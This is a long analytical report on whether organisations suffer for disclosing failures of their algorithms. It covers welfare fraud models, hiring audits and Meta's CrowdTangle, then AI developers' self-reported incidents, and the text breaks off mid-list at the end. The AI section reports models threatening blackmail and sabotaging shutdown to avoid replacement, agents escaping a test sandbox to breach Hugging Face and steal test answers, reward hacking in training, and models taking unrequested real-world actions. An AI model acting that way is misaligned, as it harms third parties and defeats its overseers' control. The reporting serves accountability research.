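Rotterdam was only comparatively open. It released the source code, the list of variables and its own performance evaluations, but held back the file that calculates the scores. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes a year-long dispute over this file. Like the other public bodies that the journalists approached, the city argued that fraudsters could use the file to cheat. The journalists replied that the most influential variable was age, which is hard to change. The city offered to create artificial data for them, and later to let them run tests in its basement, but withdrew both offers. It released the file after an appeal hearing in September 2022.

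The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds. It sent charts instead, but accidentally left the real records in the code behind them. The audit therefore depended on this mistake, as well as on the city's partial openness and the threat of a court case.

Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* explains that the model file let the journalists change one characteristic at a time. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when they gave everyone in the data poor Dutch as when they gave everyone good Dutch. It flagged more than five times as many when they turned everyone into a migrant mother as when they turned everyone into a single Dutch man. They also found a bias-detection script in the city's code, and the city confirmed it had never used the script.

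The journalists did not learn which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could show that the model rated some groups as more suspicious, but not that it was more often wrong about them.

Rotterdam suspended its model in mid-2021, over a year before handing over the model file and well before the journalists published in March 2023. The city says that its own checks had found bias it could not remove. Openness therefore did not cause the suspension, although Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) states that the journalists' investigation forced it. Openness did lead to embarrassing coverage, including a four-part series in *Wired* with a story titled "This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life".

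Cities and agencies that refused access still drew some criticism. The same series criticised Denmark's welfare agency for the personal data it fed into its models. In Spain, where the journalists had less technical access, they wrote about the caseworkers who used the algorithms. But Rotterdam's critics had exact figures, linked to the city by name, for how much its model disadvantaged each group.

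Rotterdam's openness made it an attractive target, and so did the claims made about its model. Accenture, the consulting firm that helped build the model, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a city politician had said that there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs. The journalists were grateful for these clear claims to test. Lyon and Maxwell's activist, who targets companies that boast, would also have chosen Rotterdam.

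The evidence that Rotterdam became less open is weak. The city called the findings instructive and said that other governments should know about the risks. It promised "maximum transparency" for the replacement model but declined to share any details. That could be a reaction to bad publicity, or just reluctance to show unfinished work. Rotterdam had released the first model only after a year of persuasion, so it wasn't very open to begin with.

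### Amsterdam's open trial

In early 2023 the same newsroom asked Amsterdam for a similar model, called Smart Check, which the city was still developing. Amsterdam complied at once. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists were surprised, and after reading the documents they concluded that the city had been forthcoming because it had worked hard to make the model fair. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, and the city had deliberately left out age, gender and nationality.

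Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them on its own computers, returning only totals. The work took eight months, and the journalists had to trust the city not to change the numbers. They saw no sign that it did, although the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city reduced this gap by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less. But when it tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, though it was meant to send fewer.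 The city had reported most of these problems in its own documents, but the journalists found that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, a bias the city hadn't looked for.

Amsterdam stopped the trial in November 2023, a year and a half before the journalists published their findings, but fear of criticism still seems to have influenced the decision. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot with so much bias and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me". The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

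The caseworkers took over again. Amsterdam's own analysis had found that they, like the model in the trial, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. It dropped a model whose tests had been published and kept using caseworkers with a similar fault. This may be the nearest thing to a disclosure penalty in either city, and it happened inside a single organisation.

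The comparison isn't quite fair to the city, though. Smart Check had also failed at its main task, which was a good reason to stop it even without the bias. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, so the city couldn't measure the two side by side.

Amsterdam gave up its system after scrutiny, but it didn't become more secretive. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser there, told the journalists that the city would not use AI to assess applicants again. An operator that abandons its system has nothing left to disclose, and a researcher counting how much operators publish could mistake that for a retreat from transparency.

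Coverage of Amsterdam was much more sympathetic than coverage of Rotterdam, and described a careful attempt that went wrong. Amsterdam's greater openness may have helped, but the city had also built a better-designed system and ended the trial quickly. It is therefore unclear from these two cases how much of the goodwill was due to openness.

### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has kept an open system running despite years of criticism. Since 2016 its child-welfare office has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports of suspected neglect from 1 to 20, which helps staff decide which families to investigate. The county published an account of how the model works, an ethical review and an outside evaluation.

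Critics drew on the county's openness. Virginia Eubanks devoted part of her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* to the tool. In 2022 the Associated Press, citing Carnegie Mellon University research, reported that the tool had recommended mandatory investigation for a disproportionate number of Black children. County officials called the research hypothetical because staff could override the tool. The researchers had also found that staff decisions narrowed the racial gap. This finding favoured the county, and nobody could have established it without the county's data. Oregon dropped a similar tool within months of the AP report.

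Allegheny County clearly had more than its share of audits, but it kept using the tool and sharing data. In 2023, researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published another critical study, using data that the county had provided.

A closed tool in the same field did worse. Illinois used software from a private supplier that kept its workings secret. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in 2017 that the software had rated thousands of children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, while failing to flag some who did die. The state stopped using it. Caseworkers didn't need to know how the software produced these scores to see that they were useless, so secrecy gave the supplier little protection.

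### CrowdTangle

Facebook is a much clearer example of retreat. In 2016 it bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts got the most likes, comments and shares. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, began using it to publish daily lists of the ten best-performing link posts from American pages. Right-wing commentators dominated the lists, and many readers concluded that they dominated Facebook as a whole.

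Facebook objected that a post with many reactions isn't necessarily one that many people see. The objection was reasonable, but outsiders couldn't check it because Facebook didn't publish view counts. TikTok had no comparable tool at the time, so outsiders couldn't compile a similar list for it.

In 2021 Roose described an argument inside Facebook over how much to share. One senior executive had complained that the company's own tools were helping journalists tell the wrong story. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team that year and started publishing its own reports on the most-viewed posts. The *New York Times* then revealed that Facebook had shelved an earlier report, in which the most-viewed link was a news story suggesting that a coronavirus vaccine might have killed a doctor. This was selective disclosure, since Facebook published the later report but released the earlier one after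 the newspaper exposed it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in 2022 and closed the tool in August 2024. The executives' messages make the shutdown better evidence of motive than Twitter's decision to charge for its data. But Meta also said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture, and its replacement does include figures for views. Academics and non-profit researchers can apply to use the replacement, but most news organisations can't. Some researchers may therefore have gained information, while the people whose stories had embarrassed the company lost it.

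In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation of Meta under the Digital Services Act, partly because it suspected that Meta was phasing out CrowdTangle during an election period without an adequate replacement.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was supposed to make disclosure compulsory. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring has had to pay for an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio satisfies this part of the law by publishing it.

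The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers using the same software can have different duties if one gives the software's score more weight.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for information about 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and some may have hidden the report where a student couldn't find it in half an hour. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders who find no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law. They also wrote to the employers, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

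An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to stay silent. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring a discrimination case that costs more. No federal safe harbor protects employers who publish. Auditors have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

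The reports the students found are consistent with this. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8 for at least some groups. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

A larger collection makes the withholding look less systematic. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers and software suppliers were evidently willing to publish an unflattering number. Because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, though, even a small share of low ratios can affect many audits.

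Some operators that published audits may have regretted it. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. The operators behind the other 12 might have stopped publishing, stopped using the tool or posted the new report somewhere else. It would help to know whether the 12 unmatched reports from 2023 showed worse results than the 13 matched ones, although so few reports could give only a rough answer.

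Audits that disclosed gaps in their data also faced a small penalty. Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and audits leave those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the tool selected 45 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for every audit that gave the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, or 28% under a milder assumption. They could not do this calculation for audits that didn't report the number.

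### Whom the city checked

The city's enforcement was even more lopsided. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies, all from lists of published audits that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled. Employers that had posted nothing could not be on those lists, so the department reviewed only companies that had published an audit.

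One review of 32 companies found one problem. The New York State Comptroller then examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as auditor independence and data quality, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). There is no comparable figure for employers that published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints from job applicants to learn about silent employers, and this barely worked. Applicants usually can't tell whether a tool has scored them. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

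The department agreed to review published audits more thoroughly, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond those in complaints. If it keeps to this, employers that publish audits will face tougher inspections, while those that don't will face about the same risk as before. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that performs these audits, and DLA Piper sells legal advice about them, so both firms benefit if employers worry about enforcement. But the pattern they describe comes from the comptroller's findings, and it is the strongest evidence of selection in any of these cases.

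Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote, and the comptroller found such actions were rare. But lawyers are already preparing for tougher inspections. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their audits, which their lawyers can keep confidential. Employers might fix more faults as a result, but the public would not learn what the review found.

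### Face analysis after *Gender Shades*

Public criticism can also improve the product. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

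| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three original companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the follow-up, did worse than any of them. This doesn't quite prove that the audited companies improved more, because Amazon and Kairos were tested only once and might have been improving too. The follow-up also used the same photographs as the first audit, so the original companies could have prepared for them. Even so, a fall from 34.5% to 4.1% in a few months is hard to explain without the audit.

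None of the five companies had opened its system. The auditors sent photographs and recorded the answers, so the study is evidence about the effects of scrutiny, not openness. It is still relevant because it shows how being singled out can benefit an owner. Microsoft had a week of bad press in early 2018 and a much better product by the autumn. Amazon avoided the first round of criticism, then had to defend one of the worst results in the second.

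The benefits reached beyond the companies in the test. Raji and colleagues point out that the US government's regular tests of face recognition had failed for years to measure differences between demographic groups, and began to do so only after *Gender Shades*. The tests then showed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. They covered dozens of developers, most of which no outside auditor had criticised.

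## What happened to AI companies that reported their own failures

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card that included alarming test results. In one test, Anthropic gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to replace it with a newer model and was having an affair. When prompted to consider the long-term consequences, the model often threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. The testers had designed the scenario to make the model choose between accepting shutdown and resorting to manipulation.

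*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes how people reacted when Anthropic reported its model's misbehaviour in tests. Journalists wrote headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". People on social media attacked Anthropic over another test, in which the model had reported its users to the authorities for unethical behaviour, and some said the results would make users distrust the company. Anthropic had released the model with its strictest safeguards yet because of the tests, but some critics didn't find that reassuring enough.

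Goldman thought the backlash would probably make other companies less open. But two of them had already published less before the headlines appeared in May. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model card weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card at all, saying it wasn't a "frontier" model. Critics also faulted both companies for publishing too little.

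Within days of the Claude launch, the research firm Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for turning it off, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Palisade's test was different from Anthropic's, so it doesn't show whether o3 would have blackmailed anyone. But Claude wasn't the only model to resist shutdown, though a customer who had read only the headlines about it might have thought so.

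Anthropic also remained associated with the story for a long time. In 2026 the company said that it had traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil, and that newer models no longer did it. Announcing the fix almost inevitably reminded people of the problem, and Gulf News reported it under the headline *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

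The blackmail happened only in a test, so any harm to Anthropic came from publishing the result. This makes Opus 4 a clearer example of harm from disclosure than the 2026 cases, which had real victims. But Goldman describes only headlines and angry posts, with no lost customers, fines or investigations.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was, and stated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and they had escaped the test environment and stolen the test answers from Hugging Face's database.

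OpenAI reported itself before anyone had publicly accused it, but the report wasn't entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and made the attack public, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators might still have traced the attack to it, and its silence would then have looked like a cover-up.

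OpenAI gained some goodwill by coming forward. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" and thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Over the next week, critics mostly said that OpenAI had revealed too little. Three days after the announcement, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account.

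At the end of July, Hugging Face published a report that ran to 23 printed pages, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original announcement. Forlini contrasted the two in the headline of another article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face had revealed much more about its own security failure than OpenAI had about its testing, and it got better publicity. This suggests that people were annoyed with OpenAI for holding back, though it isn't a fair test of openness because journalists naturally sympathise with a victim.

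OpenAI eventually published a 37-page report on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted a damaging part of the report, evidence that OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for succeeding. Without the report, a lawyer suing OpenAI would probably have needed a court order to learn this.

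### What OpenAI let METR investigate

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis from the six-day outside investigation described earlier. The researchers focused on 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Their terms did not cover OpenAI's own investigation of the breach, and OpenAI did not pay them.

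In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR stated that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The limits on scope probably mattered more. METR could describe what the agents did that week, but it could not judge how well OpenAI had investigated the breach.

METR has since called for much better access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requests, which include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. A commenter on a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted AI companies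 to give investigators the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

OpenAI attracted criticism by giving outsiders partial access. But METR and the commenter were both asking for more access, so refusing an outside investigation would not have satisfied either of them.

### Incidents that nobody else had noticed

Anthropic's disclosure is a clearer case of self-reporting. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour by its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models had reached the real internet from a test environment run by the security firm Irregular and had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic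 had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic could probably have kept them secret. It found them only by searching 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records of such runs.

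Suppose another developer had the same 141,006 runs but read only a random tenth of them. Even if its staff recognised every bad run they read, they would have about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six bad runs. The developer could then truthfully announce that a review of more than 14,000 runs had found no break-ins. It would look safer than Anthropic, and the victims would not know that their systems had been broken into.

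Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, in which investigating a problem makes it easier for others to discover, predicts that companies will avoid searches like this one. Anthropic searched anyway and gave OpenAI's disclosure as its reason, so one company's self-report led directly to another's. Anthropic also commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other developers to review their own tests. Going second may have been easier, since OpenAI had already faced the worst of the reaction.

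Anthropic tried to distinguish its failures from OpenAI's by pointing out that its models had used an internet connection someone had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had found a new vulnerability to escape. Anthropic had also told its models that they had no internet access, so they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

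*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, described Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents together. Comparing the two companies by number of victims would be misleading. Anthropic reported three hacked organizations, while OpenAI's announcement centred on one, Hugging Face. But Hugging Face suffered a much deeper intrusion than Anthropic's victims seem to have, and OpenAI later added that its models had also got into accounts on several other services.

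### Subpoenas, lawsuits and a bill

Officials, lawyers and campaigners took a series of actions against the two companies in the second half of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| June | Several states subpoenaed OpenAI | Safety of ChatGPT's users |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | The Hugging Face breach, as an example of AI escaping control |
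| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI | The breach |
| Mid-September | The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law | Risk assessments that OpenAI hadn't published |
| 28 September | Florida's attorney general asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI | Inadequate safety measures |
| 29 September | A public interest law group sued OpenAI | The breach |
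| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Potential safety risks |
| Early October | A White House task force told all developers to report incidents immediately | Anthropic's models' use of a government website |
| 14 October | The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible consumer protection violations |
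| 14 October | A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI | Allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety |
| 26 October | The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives | Possible harm to consumers |

Several of the actions in this table had nothing to do with the disclosures. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported the first subpoena on 13 June, before the breach. The states' lawsuit in October was about what OpenAI had told ordinary users, including children. OpenAI would probably have faced both even if its agents had never accessed Hugging Face.

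The bill, the Alabama subpoena and the private lawsuit do concern the breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's sponsors introduced it only two days after OpenAI came forward. The disclosure made these actions possible in the sense that it let everyone know whom to sue. But a company whose software breaks into another company's servers can expect legal trouble however the facts emerge. The penalty for disclosing is only the legal trouble that OpenAI would have avoided by keeping quiet, which might not have been much, since a criminal complaint had already been filed.

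Florida's request for an injunction shows that information can hurt a company even if the company hasn't published it. The state's attorney general cited an Axios report from two days earlier, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Axios had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed.

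Hardly any of the state and private actions in the table targeted Anthropic, although it had admitted to more break-ins than OpenAI. If prosecutors simply went after companies that confessed, more of them should have pursued Anthropic. The difference might be because Anthropic's victims were anonymous, its intrusions were less sophisticated, and it came forward without pressure from a victim. State officials also have more reason to pay attention to OpenAI because ChatGPT has an enormous number of users.

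### Did the disclosures cause the FTC's inquiry?

The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, is the agency that most clearly pursued OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies reported their failures in July, and the FTC confirmed its investigation in September. In October, they were the first two companies to receive its demands for documents. This sequence might suggest that the FTC acted because of what they had published.

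However, the inquiry may be older than the disclosures. Walker wrote that it predated OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, but the same sentence says it had been underway "for weeks", which is an odd description of more than two months. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says that the FTC launched it "this summer", which could mean before or after 21 July. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, date it only to "earlier this year". If Walker is right, the disclosures cannot have started the inquiry, but the other two reports are too imprecise to confirm or rule out Walker's account.

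The disclosures could still have influenced what the FTC asked for. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands were more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The requests about incidents follow from what the companies had published, while marketing and privacy are standard subjects for a consumer protection agency. A self-report can therefore make an existing investigation more precise even if it doesn't trigger a new one.

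The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also complained that AI companies were trying to panic Americans into supporting regulations that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. An official who thinks this way may distrust a company for publicising dangers, whether or not it has had any failures. The company would then be penalized for its openness, but not by auditors.

Capelouto and Gold's article adds that the inquiry covers METR. Curi likewise reported that the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later. If the agency can obtain whatever an auditor has seen, developers may be more reluctant to let auditors look at sensitive material. Scrutiny would then reduce transparency even if no developer published less.

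### Why the FTC might single out Anthropic

On 26 October the FTC told Axios that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency wouldn't name the companies. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) wrote that the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors, in its stock market filing, to expect disproportionate government scrutiny.

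This is weaker evidence of a disclosure penalty than it first appears. Anthropic had volunteered failures that nobody else knew about, but it had also been quarrelling with the Trump administration for other reasons. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and a June 2026 government order restricting exports led to some of its newest models going offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed that order partly to a clash of personalities. Among other things, Anthropic had dismissed a report by Amazon and brought in a cybersecurity expert whom officials saw as a "radical Democrat".

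Openness played some part in the June dispute. Axios called Anthropic the loudest of the leading developers on safety and said it had spooked the administration with its own model's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's transparency as "seeming to backfire" and quoted Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who feared that developers would keep more models in-house and thought they might be less willing to talk to the government about vulnerabilities. A few weeks later, Anthropic published the results of its July review, so it at least didn't behave as he expected.

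Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the FTC's attention to Anthropic is due to the company's disclosures and how much to its politics. A useful comparison would be a developer that made similar admissions but was on better terms with the White House.

### Penalties for finding out late

In October, Anthropic reported more cases of its models doing things nobody had asked for. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

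Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. None had been processed, and the department's systems were never compromised. The White House task force responded by telling all AI developers, including those that had never admitted anything, to report such incidents immediately, so Anthropic's rivals shared the consequences of its disclosure. Anthropic still got the bad publicity, and Curi's report on the FTC's document demands calls Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent".

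The Philadelphia police complained about the delay. The model had sent the tip in July, Anthropic discovered it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Since most of the roughly two-month delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, the police were mainly criticising the company for failing to monitor its model.

This criticism of slow detection gives developers a good incentive to search their records sooner. Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal for larger fines on firms that haven't looked for their own violations is similar. But the public can measure the delay only if a company eventually reports the incident, so a developer that never found the false tip would have faced no complaint about being late.

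### The assessments OpenAI didn't publish

The Midas Project complained about missing information. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview) and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings.

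OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had published assessments of the models under an older framework, which doesn't include loss of control. One of them gave Astra OpenAI's highest rating for hacking risk, "critical", meaning the model could carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI had therefore been frank about the serious danger of hacking, but the Midas Project was objecting to its silence about loss of control, which the Hugging Face breach had just made very topical.

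This is a penalty for disclosing too little, since publishing the ratings would have prevented the complaint. But OpenAI's openness also contributed slightly, because it had chosen specific rules that an outsider could check by reading its system cards. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project. A company that had promised only to "consider relevant risks" could have released the same models and been harder to accuse.

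California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, so the fine for three violations would be at most $3 million. If the missing ratings were bad, paying the fine might hurt the company less than publishing them. The New York employers who kept their hiring audits private faced a similar choice.

### Companies that reported nothing

The best way to find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic suffered for disclosing would be to compare them with a developer that had similar incidents and kept them secret. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are the obvious candidates. Coverage of the FTC's inquiry doesn't mention any of them publishing a comparable review of its own tests. They also hadn't received the document demands that OpenAI and Anthropic got in October, though the FTC said it would send more demands later and that people at other companies already had to testify.

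A disclosure penalty could explain that pattern, but so could other factors. OpenAI and Anthropic make the most capable models, so regulators concerned about dangerous AI would probably start with them anyway. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI may also have had no comparable incidents, perhaps because they tested their models' hacking ability less aggressively or isolated the tests better. Outsiders can't distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that hasn't looked. In the economic models, this uncertainty lets firms hide failures.

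These rivals have faced some regulatory scrutiny despite staying silent about incidents. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reported an earlier inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC demanded information from seven companies, including Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), but not from Anthropic. It evidently chose companies whose chatbots young people might use, whether or not they had reported failures.

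The second inquiry could produce better evidence if the FTC extends it. If the FTC sends similar demands to Google and Meta, it may simply have started with OpenAI and Anthropic. The case for a disclosure penalty will be much stronger if it investigates the two self-reporters for years and barely questions anyone else, especially if a rival is later found to have concealed a break-in.

### What the two companies disclosed afterwards

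Neither company became visibly less open in the months after July. OpenAI published a short announcement, then seven bullet points, then the 37-page report, even though the Alabama subpoena arrived the same week as the report. In late September it announced that it was halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had performed poorly in safety tests. Few people outside the company would have known about those results otherwise.

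Anthropic also became more candid about the causes of its incidents. In July it had emphasised the misconfigured test environment. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

In the same post, Anthropic volunteered that it had found faults in more than 10% of its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn), and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about them. It suspected that such faults had contributed to the break-ins. It also disclosed that it had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its thinking. Axios' *Anthropic paused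 some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) led with Anthropic's pauses in training and testing after the break-ins, and noted that OpenAI had also paused some of its work.

These disclosures are decent but limited evidence against a rapid retreat from transparency. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave their lawyers a reason to want known problems disclosed. The task force's instruction in October also makes later reports to the government less voluntary than the ones in July. Nobody outside the companies knows what they decided not to publish, but Axios' report of undisclosed incidents in September suggests there were many incidents they could have withheld.

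The legal risk may grow as the reports get better. Hoefer points out that a candid report can reveal what engineers knew and when, which is evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. A company might therefore tell the government about a failure but tell the public very little. Federal agencies have now set up channels for such reports, so a drop in published incidents wouldn't necessarily mean companies had stopped reporting them.

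Anthropic proposed an outside investigation of its own incidents that would give METR more access than OpenAI had allowed. On 30 July, almost four weeks before METR published its analysis of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could run the models involved. Anthropic was still planning the review at the end of August, a month before news broke that the FTC was investigating METR as well.

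## Evidence from environmental disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic are only two companies, and they differ from their rivals in too many ways to tell how much self-reporting hurt them. American factories and waste sites provide a much larger sample. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1995 and 2020. The EPA also keeps inspection records, so researchers can compare facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that didn't.

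### What the EPA offered

After companies such as Coors investigated their own pollution and then faced fines for what they found, several American states passed laws that kept environmental audits confidential or protected the companies from penalties. The EPA disliked the secrecy and set out an alternative in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), usually known as the Audit Policy.

An EPA fine has two parts. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and the other, the "gravity" part, is the punishment. Under the Audit Policy, the EPA waives the whole punishment if the company meets nine conditions:

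1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or another systematic search.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the monitoring that revealed the violation.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 10 days (21 days since 2000).
4. It came forward before an inspection began, an outsider complained or a whistleblower reported it.
5. It fixed the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
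6. It agreed to take steps to stop the violation from happening again.
7. It had no recent record of the same or a similar violation.
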